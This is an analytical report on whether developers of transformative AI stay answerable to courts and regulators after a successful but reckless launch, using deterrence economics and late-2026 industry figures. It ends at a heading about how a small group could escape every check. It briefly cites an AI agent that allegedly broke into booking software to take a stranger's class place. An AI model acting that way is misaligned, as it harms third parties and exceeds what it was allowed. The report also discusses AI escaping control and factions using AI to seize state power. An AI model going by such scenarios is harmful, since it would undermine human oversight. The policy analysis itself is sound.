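# Whether the makers of transformative AI would remain answerable after they succeed

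## The argument and the terms it needs

A company that builds a powerful AI system, or a government that orders one, makes decisions that mostly endanger people who had no part in them. Societies control such decisions partly by letting the maker act as it sees fit and threatening that courts, regulators or voters will punish it if things go wrong. One objection to relying on that threat is that advanced AI may leave a successful maker so rich or powerful that nobody could punish it. A maker that expected this would have reason to fear punishment if its gamble failed, but much less reason if it succeeded.

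Suppose a firm's engineers finish a system that can do most office work and a good deal of scientific research. The staff who tested it estimate a one in ten chance that it will escape human control and kill perhaps a million people, so by their figures the expected death toll from releasing it is a hundred thousand. The directors read the estimate and release the system anyway. No disaster follows. Two years later the firm is the richest on earth, and several governments run their tax offices and military logistics on its software.

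It is hard to see who could call the directors to account, or for what. Nobody died, so nobody can sue over a death, and the shareholders are happy with the result. A legislature might summon the chief executive and ask about the estimate, but the danger has passed and the state now depends on the firm.

### What it means to be answerable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", his word for a court, parliament, auditor or anyone else to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Later writers on AI have borrowed this definition. In this report, a maker is answerable when all three conditions hold.

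Some writers use the word more narrowly. Andreas Schedler, quoted by Ackerman (2004) in *Accountability & Society*, used "answerability" only for the duty of officials to inform and explain, and called the power to punish them "enforcement". *An Interactionist View of Accountability* likewise treats answerability as the first step of a longer process. The invented firm could easily satisfy Schedler's duty by publishing four hundred pages on its testing and sending a witness to every hearing. It would not be answerable in the fuller sense unless somebody could also impose consequences on it.

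Bovens thought that the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone ever imposes it, separates a real account from the "non-committal provision of information". Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, is blunter: without sanction there is no accountability. His example is Clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that bound the king of England. Twenty-five elected barons were to keep watch over the charter, any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and behind the complaint stood the barons' "might", which Kun takes to mean military force. The clause could only be worth as much as the army the barons were able to raise. (A consequence need not be so grand. Bovens counts a minister's resignation, or a career that bad publicity ruins.)

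The firm might in principle have to answer to every kind of forum he lists: elected representatives, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups. He had public institutions in mind, but each forum has some counterpart for a company. He also describes a "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding out who inside an organisation did what. With AI, the problem extends outside the organisation. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility for an AI agent's actions may be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that deployed the agent and the user who gave it the task. "The maker" below means the organisation that took the decision together with the people who took it on the organisation's behalf. The organisation and these people can end up in different positions, since a director who leaves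 a rich firm may lose access to its lawyers.

It is less obvious what the firm would answer for than who would hold it to account. It exposed outsiders to a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and people disagree about whether that alone deserves a penalty. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* recounts one such disagreement, over a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to govern advanced AI through broad investment in the companies that build it. Wei Dai objected that the scheme would reward lab leaders and early investors for raising existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Bostrom replied that nobody currently taxes people for raising it, and that it might be bad to impose retroactive financial penalties on them for following the incentives society had set. He thought moral praise and blame were better tools, although he considered higher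 taxes compatible with his scheme as long as they stayed well short of 100%. So some people would think the invented firm had done nothing a court should punish, even if a court could punish it.

### Before the outcome and after it

Bovens calls accountability "in nature retrospective": actors give their account after the fact. He adds that many of them expect the verdict and adjust their plans to it, so a future penalty can influence a decision today. Ackerman disagrees about the timing, pointing out that nobody has to wait until a highway exists to ask how its builders drew up the plan or organised the site. He cites the American Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to disclose and justify a new regulation, and defend it in court if challenged, before the regulation takes effect.

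"After the fact" can mean after the decision or after the outcome, and the difference is large here. A regulator that fined the invented firm the morning after the release would be acting after the decision, but while everyone still faced the one-in-ten danger. A *later sanction* is a penalty that a body decides on once it knows the outcome. A *prior rule* is a requirement that applies before or during the decision, whatever the outcome, such as a licence, a compulsory test or an outside body's power of veto. Someone still has to enforce a prior rule. If the firm skips a compulsory test and the regulator does nothing until the firm is the richest on earth, the fine for skipping it becomes a later sanction.

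The most familiar later sanction for a government is the next election. Ackerman lists this delay among the structural defects of elections and warns of officials who behave as "short term dictators" between votes.

### Transformative AI and irreversible decisions

A drug company or a bank can also take a gamble, win it and hire good lawyers. The argument depends on a success big enough to change what the reviewing bodies can do, so it uses the idea of *transformative AI*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, adopted the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. It has since complained that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of AI and a "4th industrial revolution" sounds so similar and usually promises much less. *The Transformative Potential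 of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also found the definition vague. The definition's examples include systems that outperform humans in a wide array of jobs, or that make major contributions to science, but it is hard to say when such advances would add up to an industrial revolution. This vagueness is only a limited problem here, because the question is whether the maker's power grows enough to disrupt a review. A change in the economy or the balance of power about as large as the industrial revolution might do that.

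A decision is *irreversible* when nobody can undo its main effects, once they appear, without unbearable expense or harm. Engineers normally learn from failures and try again. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that the makers of vastly superhuman AI would not necessarily get "unlimited retries", because they might learn of a problem only when it was too late to act. Success can also be irreversible, though less visibly. If hospitals, banks and armies have rebuilt their work around one firm's system, a court that finds its release wrongful cannot order them all to return to how they worked before.

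### Four combinations, and the awkward one

A decision can be careful or reckless, judged by what the maker knew and did at the time, and it can turn out well or badly.

| | Turns out well for the maker | Turns out badly for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful decision** | Deserved success | Accident |
| **Reckless decision** | Dangerous success | Reckless failure |

"Careful" means that the maker took proper precautions and that the remaining danger was one it could fairly ask others to bear. The columns record how things went for the maker, since the argument is about what happens to it after the decision. Other people may have done well or badly in either column.

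Much of the current debate about AI liability concerns accidents. Axios describes a core dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only for harm that results from failing to take reasonable precautions. A reckless firm that causes harm pays under either rule, while a careful firm that causes harm pays only under strict liability. Neither rule gives anyone a claim against a reckless firm that has harmed nobody.

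A *dangerous success* is a decision that imposed an unacceptable risk or harm on others but turned out well for those who made it. The term covers three rather different things.

The hypothetical firm's release was a gamble that turned out well. It harmed nobody and may have left many people better off. The complaint is only about a risk that never materialised, so there is no victim to bring a case and no loss to measure.

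Now suppose that the same release had also emptied a few million people's savings accounts through fraud that the firm had foreseen and decided to tolerate. Its success would then have enriched its makers at other people's expense. The victims could count their losses and sue under ordinary law, though they might not win against such an opponent. Axios reports a similar case on a very small scale. A man in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took somebody else's place.

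The third case is a deliberate seizure of power, in which a faction inside a company or a government uses the system to take control of the state, as coup leaders have done by older means. "Reckless" is too mild a word for this, because the harm to others is part of the plan. The plotters seek power over courts and legislatures, which in the other two cases is a by-product of the maker's success.

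One kind can lead to another, since a firm that gets rich by a lucky gamble may later have the means for a seizure.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The sanction comes after the outcome.
2. Failure leaves the maker weak enough to punish, while success may leave it far stronger than it was.
3. Enough power defeats the review, because the maker can capture the reviewing body (bring it to serve those it should be reviewing), delay it, or rewrite the rules it applies.
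4. The maker foresees all this when it decides.
5. So the threat of sanction weighs on the maker only through the prospect of failing.

Premises 1 to 4 make claims of fact, and each could be false. Premise 5 is an inference from them.

The first premise is a claim about how societies have arranged their penalties, and it holds for only some arrangements. Lawsuits for damages fit it. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, published by the Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability for the developers of the most powerful systems "IF they cause catastrophic harm" (capitals in the original). *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) calls for more attention to remedies after the event, on the ground that nobody can predict all the harms of AI in advance, and for answers about who is responsible for a harm and what compensation is fair. Licensing does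 not fit the premise, and neither does the approach that OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* seems to favour when it concludes, from the possibility of existential risk, that "we can't just be reactive".

The second premise compares two futures. In the first, the makers fail, and the premise is only that they could not then fend off their judges. They might still be unable to pay for the harm they caused. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, points out that beyond a certain size of harm a company has no further financial reason to care how much worse things get. For the other future, Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, a post by Ajeya Cotra, describes how a successful maker could become powerful enough to fend off its judges. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous advantage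 in capability, and law enforcement and the military might come to rely wholly on one company. Cotra makes this conditional on how fast AI progresses, and the word "may" in the premise reflects the same condition.

The third claim is about institutions. In its mildest form, it would be true if a rich firm could outlast a lawsuit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) predicts that suits against AI companies will take years and end in fines too small to matter to them, and therefore recommends making executives personally liable. Kun goes further and says that the people and organisations to whom AI gives power "might simply refuse to be held accountable".

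The fourth concerns what a few directors or officials think. The idea is at least not obscure, since a commenter raised a version of it online in reply to Weil's proposal for AI liability. Whether those directors or officials believe it, and whether it affects what they do, are separate questions.

The fifth follows only if "defeats" in the third means "always defeats". It also concerns only the threat of sanction, not the other things that might hold a maker back, such as conscience, objections from its staff, or the fact that its directors would live through the disaster too.

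### The strong claim and the weak claim

The argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, once a maker has succeeded on a transformative scale, the chance that it still faces a review and bears the penalty is zero. In the weak version, this chance falls as the success grows.

Call the chance of answering *q*, the chance of failing *p*, and the penalty *F*, and suppose for simplicity that a failed maker always pays. The penalty that the maker should expect when it decides is then

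*pF* + (1 − *p*)*qF*.

The first term is the expected penalty from failing, and the second is the expected penalty from winning. For the invented firm, *p* is 0.1. Set *F* at 100. If a winner is as sure to be held to account as a loser (*q* = 1), the firm's expected penalty for the reckless release is 100. On the strong claim, *q* is 0, so the second term is zero and the expected penalty falls by nine-tenths, to 10. On the weak claim, the expected penalty is between 10 and 100, depending on how large a success the firm has in view. It is 82 if a modest winner has a 0.8 chance of being held to account, and 28 if the richest firm on earth has a 0.2 chance.

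A single winner on that scale who was held fully to account would refute the strong claim but not the weak one, which allows for occasional exceptions. The weak claim would be false only if the largest winners were held to account at least as often as the middling ones, which could happen if great wealth drew more scrutiny than it could buy off.

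## When punishing only failures is enough to deter

If winners never answer for what they did, the invented firm's expected penalty for its reckless release drops from 100 to 10. That might still be enough to deter it, depending on what the firm hopes to gain and whether the penalty for failing covers the harm that a failure does to other people. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly with burglars and factory owners in mind. Their basic result is a problem for the argument, because it shows that under certain conditions a society can leave everyone whose gamble succeeds unpunished and still get the right amount of caution.

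### Why lucky gambles can go unpunished

The modern theory starts with the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* appeared in 1968. He assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility (the value the person puts on each possible outcome, weighted by how likely it is) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Suppose an offender gains *Y*, a court convicts him with probability *c*, and the punishment is worth *f* to him. He expects

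*cU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*U*(*Y*).

Punishing caught offenders more heavily can make up for those who escape. If a factory does $10,000 of damage each time it dumps waste, and inspectors catch it one time in four, a fine of $40,000 means the owner pays $10,000 per dumping on average. An owner who is *risk neutral*, meaning that he cares only about averages, will then dump only when it is worth more than $10,000 to him.

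This rule allows some dumping, and economists intend it to. Fleury's *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* explains that fighting crime also costs society something, so in Becker's view there is an optimal amount of crime. Friedman's *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (1981) sets out the usual reasoning that an expected punishment equal to the damage prevents exactly the crimes that harm others more than they benefit the criminal. Friedman then shows that this is a special case of a wider rule, which also counts the cost of changing the punishment, so the best punishment can be higher or lower than the damage. For AI, the aim would be to stop only the launches whose dangers outweigh their benefits.

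Becker's offender may escape the police. A company that launches an AI system may do no harm in the first place, and for that the better model is the one in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A party spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

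*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party that always pays in full for the harm it does faces exactly this sum itself, so it chooses the same level of care. If no accident happens it pays nothing. This is no loophole, because the prospect of the full bill has already shaped the decision.

Suppose a launch has a 0.9 probability of success. Success would earn the maker $50 billion and give customers another $30 billion of value that they do not pay for, so society would gain $80 billion. Failure would earn the maker nothing and do $1,000 billion of harm to other people. On average the launch costs society $28 billion (0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 1,000), so it should not happen. A maker that must pay for all the harm from a failure expects to lose $55 billion (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000), so it holds back, even though it would keep all its winnings if the launch succeeded.

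A regulator could get the same result by charging every maker 100 to launch, whatever happens next. Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, find that sanctions for harm and sanctions for the dangerous act itself deter risk-neutral offenders equally well, but that sanctions for the act punish more people. If ten makers launched at these odds, the regulator would collect 100 from each of them, whereas a court that punished only failures would collect 1,000 from one of them on average. The court also needs less information than the regulator. Shavell (2011) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that liability does not require the state to work out the expected harm in advance, since injurers pay for the harm that occurs. To set the charge at 100, the regulator has to know that the chance of disaster is one in ten, which the maker's own employees know best.

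In this case too, imperfect enforcement can be enough to deter the maker. Victims may fail to trace a harm to its source, or each may lose too little to bother suing, which are two of the reasons Shavell gives for why injurers sometimes escape. The maker expects −55 with full enforcement. If its victims recovered their losses only half the time, it would still expect −5 (45 − 50) and hold back.

So all five premises of the argument could be true of this maker, and the prospect of failing would still deter it. The argument needs a sixth premise, that the prospect of failing is too weak a deterrent by itself.

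Making a company pay for its failures can even deter too much. Suppose a failure would do harm of 600 instead of 1,000. Society would now gain 12 on average from the launch (72 − 60), but the maker would expect to lose 15 (45 − 60) and would not launch. Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry about this situation, in which innovation is worth more to society than to the innovator, and suggest that safety standards set in advance could then reduce or replace liability. If a maker already pays in full for its failures, penalties for gambles that succeed are unnecessary and would deter some launches worth having.

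### A failure too large to pay for

Whoever owes the 1,000 must be able to pay it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies injurers who are *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay all they owe. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, since he loses everything either way. The threat is therefore limited to the smaller of the harm and his assets. A risk-neutral injurer should go ahead with an activity when its benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, but he actually does so when it exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, where *x* is his spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* his assets.

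Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with a net worth of $200 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where a serious accident could do $1 billion of harm. If the AI maker above has assets of 200, it is in the same position on a scale a thousand times larger. Its expected gain is then 45 − 20 = +25, so it launches.

The company also has less reason to be careful. Suppose that testing costs 30 and cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1%. The tested launch is worth about 39 to society on average, so society should want it. A maker able to pay for the full harm would test and then launch, for an expected gain of 9.5. The maker with assets of 200 expects to gain about 18 with testing and 25 without, so it skips the tests. Deterrence fails even though the tested launch would have been profitable.

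The choice of liability rule makes some difference. Under negligence, a maker that took proper care owes nothing, so testing wipes out its liability instead of merely making it less likely, and Shavell shows that incentives are sharper as a result. In this example a maker with assets of 270 would run the tests under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. With assets of 200 it would skip them under either. Nor can one count on such a maker to insure itself voluntarily. Full cover at a fair price would cost the untested launch 100, and four-fifths of that would go on losses that the maker would never have paid for anyway. Shavell finds that a risk-neutral injurer in this position buys no cover at all. (He discusses compulsory cover as one remedy, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, returns to it.)

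AI developers are plausibly in this position already. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers them judgment-proof "to an extent" and doubts that liability alone would make them cautious enough. He observes that the liable party's solvency usually limits liability in practice, whatever the law provides.

Deterrence now requires a penalty for winners too. Suppose a court can fine the successful maker *f* for having taken the risk, and *q* is the chance that it collects. The fine deters only if 0.9 × *q* × *f* is more than 25. A winner can pay at most 250, its original assets plus the prize, so even a fine of that size deters only if *q* is above about 0.11. A fine of 100, equal to the expected harm of the launch, needs *q* above 0.28, and a fine that took only the prize needs *q* above 0.56.

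An 11% chance of being held answerable is enough to deter the maker only because the fine is so large, at 250. Courts would have to be willing to bankrupt a firm that had harmed nobody, and the firm would have a strong incentive to make sure they never did. With the more believable fine of 100, the maker launches if it expects about a 75% chance or better of avoiding the fine.

This case relies on two separate obstacles to making the maker pay. Under the second premise, failure leaves the maker weak enough to punish but too poor to pay, and under the third, success makes it powerful and therefore hard to reach. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that earlier writers used "judgment proof injurer" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and they propose using the first term for an injurer who cannot pay and the second for one who escapes. The failed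 AI maker is judgment-proof, while the successful one is a disappearing defendant, since it has plenty of money but nobody manages to make it pay.

A winner may not need much power to escape punishment. A prize of 50 would make a company rich without putting it above the law. If its chance of answering for the gamble, *q*, were as high as 0.8, it would hold back under any of the three fines. On the strong claim that *q* is zero, it would launch. But *q* could also be zero for a weak winner if no law made its gamble an offence. The calculation is the same whether a winner escapes through power or through a gap in the law, although the remedies would differ.

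### A prize taken from other people

The example so far has assumed that success harms nobody. Suppose instead that the prize is 500, of which only 80 is new value and the other 420 is taken from other people. The maker might lock in its customers and raise the price, or use its lead to take over markets in which others had been making a living.

The 420 moves from one set of people to another, so the launch still costs society 28 on average, but the maker's expected payoff changes a great deal. Even if it can and must pay the full 1,000 for a failure, it now expects 450 − 100 = +350. With assets of 200, it expects 450 − 20 = +430.

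A maker can pay in full for every failure and still want to launch, because failures no longer account for all the harm. If the law also made it hand back the 420, a maker with enough money to cover a failure would expect 0.9 × 80 − 100 = −28, the same as society, and would not launch. The theory still holds, but it now requires the maker to answer for its success too, and almost without fail. If the maker must return only what it took, the probability *q* that it is made to do so has to exceed about 0.93.

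Even certain repayment would not deter a maker with assets of 200, which would still expect to gain 72 − 20 = 52. Only a punishment on top of repayment would stop it. If it succeeded, the most it could pay would be 700, so 0.9 × *q* × 700 has to exceed 430, which requires *q* above about 0.68.

Some of the 420 may be legal, which makes repayment harder to arrange. When a company takes its rivals' customers by selling something better, the rivals lose money, but the law does not normally treat this as an injury. Before ordering repayment, a court would have to separate the part of the prize the maker earned from the part it extracted.

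This case needs less of the second premise than the previous one. It doesn't require that failure would ruin the maker, because the prize justifies the gamble even for a maker that could pay. It does assume that success brings great gains, and it relies on the third premise, that a winner with such gains can usually defeat a review. If the third premise were false, and a winner with a prize of 500 faced a 90% chance of losing everything, the maker would hold back.

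### What a bigger prize requires

The rule behind these thresholds is fairly simple. A maker that does not launch keeps its assets, *A*. If it launches, it keeps *A* plus the prize *G* provided that the gamble succeeds and nobody makes it answer, and otherwise it ends up with nothing. (This assumes that the harm of failure exceeds its assets and that the court takes everything from a winner it does reach.) It therefore holds back only if

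(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(*A* + *G*) < *A*.

For a maker with assets of 200 and a one in ten chance of failure, the results are as follows.

| Prize (billion $) | Expected gain if winners pay nothing | Chance of answering needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | none |
| 50 | +25 | 0.11 |
| 100 | +70 | 0.26 |
| 500 | +430 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | +1,780 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | +8,980 | 0.98 |

Punishing only failures is enough to deter for prizes of up to about 22. As the prize grows beyond that, the required *q* rises towards 1, while on the weak claim the actual chance that a winner has to answer falls. The modest winner of the previous section, whose chance is 0.8, might have a prize of 50, for which 0.11 is enough. The richest firm on earth, whose chance is 0.2, might have a prize of 2,000, for which even 0.8 would not be enough. So the weak claim is sufficient when prizes are very large, and the argument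 does not require *q* ever to be exactly zero.

How fast *q* really falls is an open question, and a judgement about AI depends on it. In this example, a legal system that could strip a winner of a 500 billion prize seven times in ten would be just good enough, but six times in ten would be too few.

What counts in the formula is the size of the prize compared with what the maker already has. A company with assets of 1,000 that is chasing the same prize of 500 holds back if *q* exceeds 0.26, because it has so much to lose. A start-up with assets of 10 would need 0.98. This suggests that a threat of later sanction restrains rich, established companies better than it restrains newcomers, as long as the established companies are not also better at escaping. It also suggests that a maker whose wealth grows with each success becomes easier to deter from the next gamble, which is one of the few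 reassuring things in this arithmetic. (Again, only if somebody can still collect.)

### What the arithmetic leaves out

In these simplified examples, the maker knows the odds, has no competitors, cares only about money, and lives in a world that still has courts even after the worst outcome.

Overconfidence can defeat deterrence even when the maker pays in full. In that case, the maker holds back only if it believes the chance of failure is above about 4.8%. If its testers estimate 10% but its directors privately think the chance is closer to 4%, the directors expect a gain of 8 and launch. Shavell's liability model includes parties who underestimate a risk, and he finds that the mistake widens the gap between the care they take and the care they should take.

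When there are several makers, errors in estimating the risk also affect which of them launches. Suppose that five companies, all able to pay for a failure, put its probability at 3%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 17%. The average of these estimates is correct, but only the company that estimates 3% launches. Trout calls this a form of the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to be the one who most overestimated the item's value, and argues that the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the risks.

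Overconfidence also changes which penalties work. A maker that is certain of success ignores any threat that depends on failure, but a penalty for winners can still deter it. In the example with a prize of 50 and assets of 200, such a maker would hold back if it put its chance of being held to account after success above 0.20. The argument matters most for these makers, because a penalty that applies only to failures cannot deter them. In line with the fourth premise, deterrence depends on what the maker believes about *q*, even if that belief is wrong.

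A maker with rivals can lose money by staying out, whereas the sums above treat staying out as worth zero. If a rival will launch at the same odds anyway, and its success would destroy 100 of the maker's existing business, then staying out costs the maker 90 on average. That is worse than the −55 it expects from launching and paying for any failure. The harm the maker does by launching is also harder to identify in that situation, because the world faces much the same danger whoever goes first. A threat that stops one company but not its rivals, perhaps because they are in another country, may therefore achieve very little. The threat works much better if every maker faces it, because rivals are then less likely to launch and each maker has less fear of being overtaken.

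Becker counted an offender's gain as income "monetary plus psychic", and the people who run AI projects may want more than money. They may want scientific glory, believe that they will cure diseases, or fear that someone worse will get there first. A court cannot confiscate any of this. If such satisfaction added 100 to the value of success, the maker with a prize of 50 would need a *q* of about 0.51 instead of 0.11. If it added more than about 222, no fine would be large enough, even if the court were sure to collect it. Other motives, such as conscience or the fear of disgrace, work in the opposite direction. Shavell suggests criminal penalties, and imprisonment in particular, for people who would not be deterred by losing their assets, though he notes that these penalties are costly for society to impose. The same applies to officials who order a launch on behalf of a state, because taxpayers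 would pay any compensation and the officials would mainly have their jobs and their liberty to lose.

The makers may also like or dislike risk for its own sake. Becker cites estimates from the 1960s, covering seven kinds of felony across American states, in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the size of the punishment did. On his theory, this implies that offenders are risk lovers. A risk lover would rather face a one in ten chance of losing 1,000 than a certain charge of 100, so punishing only failures would deter him less than the expected loss suggests. But these felons are poor evidence about company directors. Some directors may be more cautious than the average investor, and punishing only failures would deter a cautious director more than the expected loss suggests.

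The hardest case is a disaster that leaves nobody to hold a trial. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" because if AI causes human extinction or something close to it, nobody could hold the liable parties or their insurers to account. Governments often step in when private insurers cannot cover a loss, but Trout adds that they too are judgment-proof against existential risks. The makers still have a reason to avoid such a disaster, since it would kill them too, but the law does not add to that reason.

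For risks of this kind the fifth premise is too generous, because even failure carries no sanction, so the first term of *pF* + (1 − *p*)*qF* disappears. Apart from penalties for smaller failures and near misses, a later sanction can then deter the maker only through the second term, by reaching the maker after it has succeeded.

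## How much power a successful AI developer or state would gain

The threat of punishing winners is only as strong as *q*, the chance that they would be held to account. The values used for *q* so far were invented, and nobody has measured the real one. But *q* depends on the winner's power relative to the bodies that might review it, and there is some evidence about that.

### Four levels of success

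| Level | What the maker has gained | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Short lead | The best system for some months, with rivals close behind | About the same as before |
| Great wealth | Hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, under laws that still bind it | Lower, to the extent that money buys delay or influence |
| Indispensable supplier | Systems that the state cannot do without | Very low for penalties that would stop the service |
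| Unchecked power | More force than any body that might review it | Zero |

At the third level the law is intact, but enforcing it hurts the state. If a court ordered the invented firm to withdraw its system, tax collection would stop. The court could still send the chief executive to prison, because the software would keep running without him. So dependence probably protects the organisation better than it protects the people who run it, unless they can credibly threaten to switch the service off.

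A maker need not reach the levels in order. A small firm might become indispensable without becoming especially rich, and a faction inside a government laboratory might go straight from a short lead to the fourth level. The strong claim, that *q* is zero, holds only at the fourth level. The weak claim is true if *q* falls at any point on the way there.

### How long a lead lasts

In late 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were roughly level in the lead. On 26 November the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave each company a score of 174 for model ability. Google and Meta were close enough to compete.

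*Open-weight* models trail them. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

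Open-weight models lag further behind proprietary ones in hacking, which matters more than most skills to anyone who wants to seize power or resist a seizure. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the best open-weight model with earlier proprietary ones and found a lag of six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

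These lags help a reviewing body, because within about half a year it could run a system as good as the one it is reviewing, on its own machines and without the maker's permission. A government could also threaten to change supplier. However, a defence ministry might refuse to use a Chinese model, so the relevant lag for an American one is probably nearer 177 days than 93.

All these comparisons cover only public models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This secrecy mattered in late 2026, when Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to find new ways of attacking two encryption standards that the United States government has backed for the age of quantum computers. For weeks researchers speculated that an AI had broken the encryption in everyday use, and outsiders had no quick way to find out. The fear was unfounded. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’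 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the published attack poses no immediate threat. Anthropic also shared the findings with outside experts and the US government, and 21 leading cryptographers judged that the findings fell "far short" of breaking the standards, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*.

A regulator would need access to a secret model to check whether it can hack a power grid, whereas cryptographers can check a proof without owning the machine that found it.

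### Wealth, much of it on paper

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. The 2026 figures are probably unaudited, because American rules require an auditor to check only the annual accounts in such a filing. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The figure for its quarterly revenue in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) comes from one unnamed person. The operating losses below come from *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian summary of American press reports and company figures.

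| Late 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $17 billion (filing, probably unaudited) | $10 billion (press, unaudited) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion (company, probably unaudited) | $10.9 billion (press, unaudited) |
| Revenue at an annual rate | $81 billion (company, unaudited) | $50 to 70 billion (press and commentators, unaudited) |
| Value | $1.75 trillion (market price, 19 November) | $1.25 trillion (private funding round) |
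| Commitments to buy computing | about $895 billion (commentator's figure) | $750 billion (commentator's figure) |

The two revenue figures are not strictly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of certain sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share. The companies' valuations are even less certain. The market price in the table is from the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, as Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports, but Parekh put the company's value at about $1.2 trillion a week later.

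Even so, success in AI has already brought great wealth quickly. You and Bye (2026) found in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the two firms' combined annual rate of revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They doubt that any company of that size has ever grown faster. However, Ehsan (2026) points to a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply, in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

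This wealth is held under ordinary law. When Anthropic listed, eleven companies in the S&P 500 were worth over a trillion dollars, and Apple, at $5.1 trillion, was worth about three times as much as Anthropic. Courts and regulators already deal, well or badly, with companies this large. Anthropic has committed to buy computing worth about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, and OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in. A firm that must keep raising money needs to keep its investors' confidence, which a serious legal threat would damage.

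Such wealth should also make the next gamble easier to deter. If the example maker has $1,750 billion to lose, and failure or a successful review would take all of it, its threshold for *q* falls from 0.68 to 0.14 for a prize of $500 billion and from 0.90 to 0.48 for a prize of $2,000 billion.

Those figures are too reassuring, though, because much of the market value is a bet on future success. Investors might mark down a firm that declined a risky launch, so it could not count on keeping its $1,750 billion.

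### Becoming hard to do without

No AI developer has clearely reached the third level. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by use and can often cut their spending or switch suppliers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026), the fund manager Dan Niles observes that price competition is increasing and that the two leaders' margins are falling. This suggests that customers can replace either supplier.

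Developers depend on others for chips, data centres, electricity and permission to build. This gives outsiders leverage over them, which governments have begun to use, at least on foreign firms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on how data centres lend computing capacity to Chinese entities, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because it lacks advanced chips.

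A supplier's power over a developer is less useful to the public if the supplier wants the developer to succeed. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares. These are chip and cloud companies, so several of the firms best placed to cut off Anthropic if it became reckless now profit from its success.

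### How a small group could escape every check

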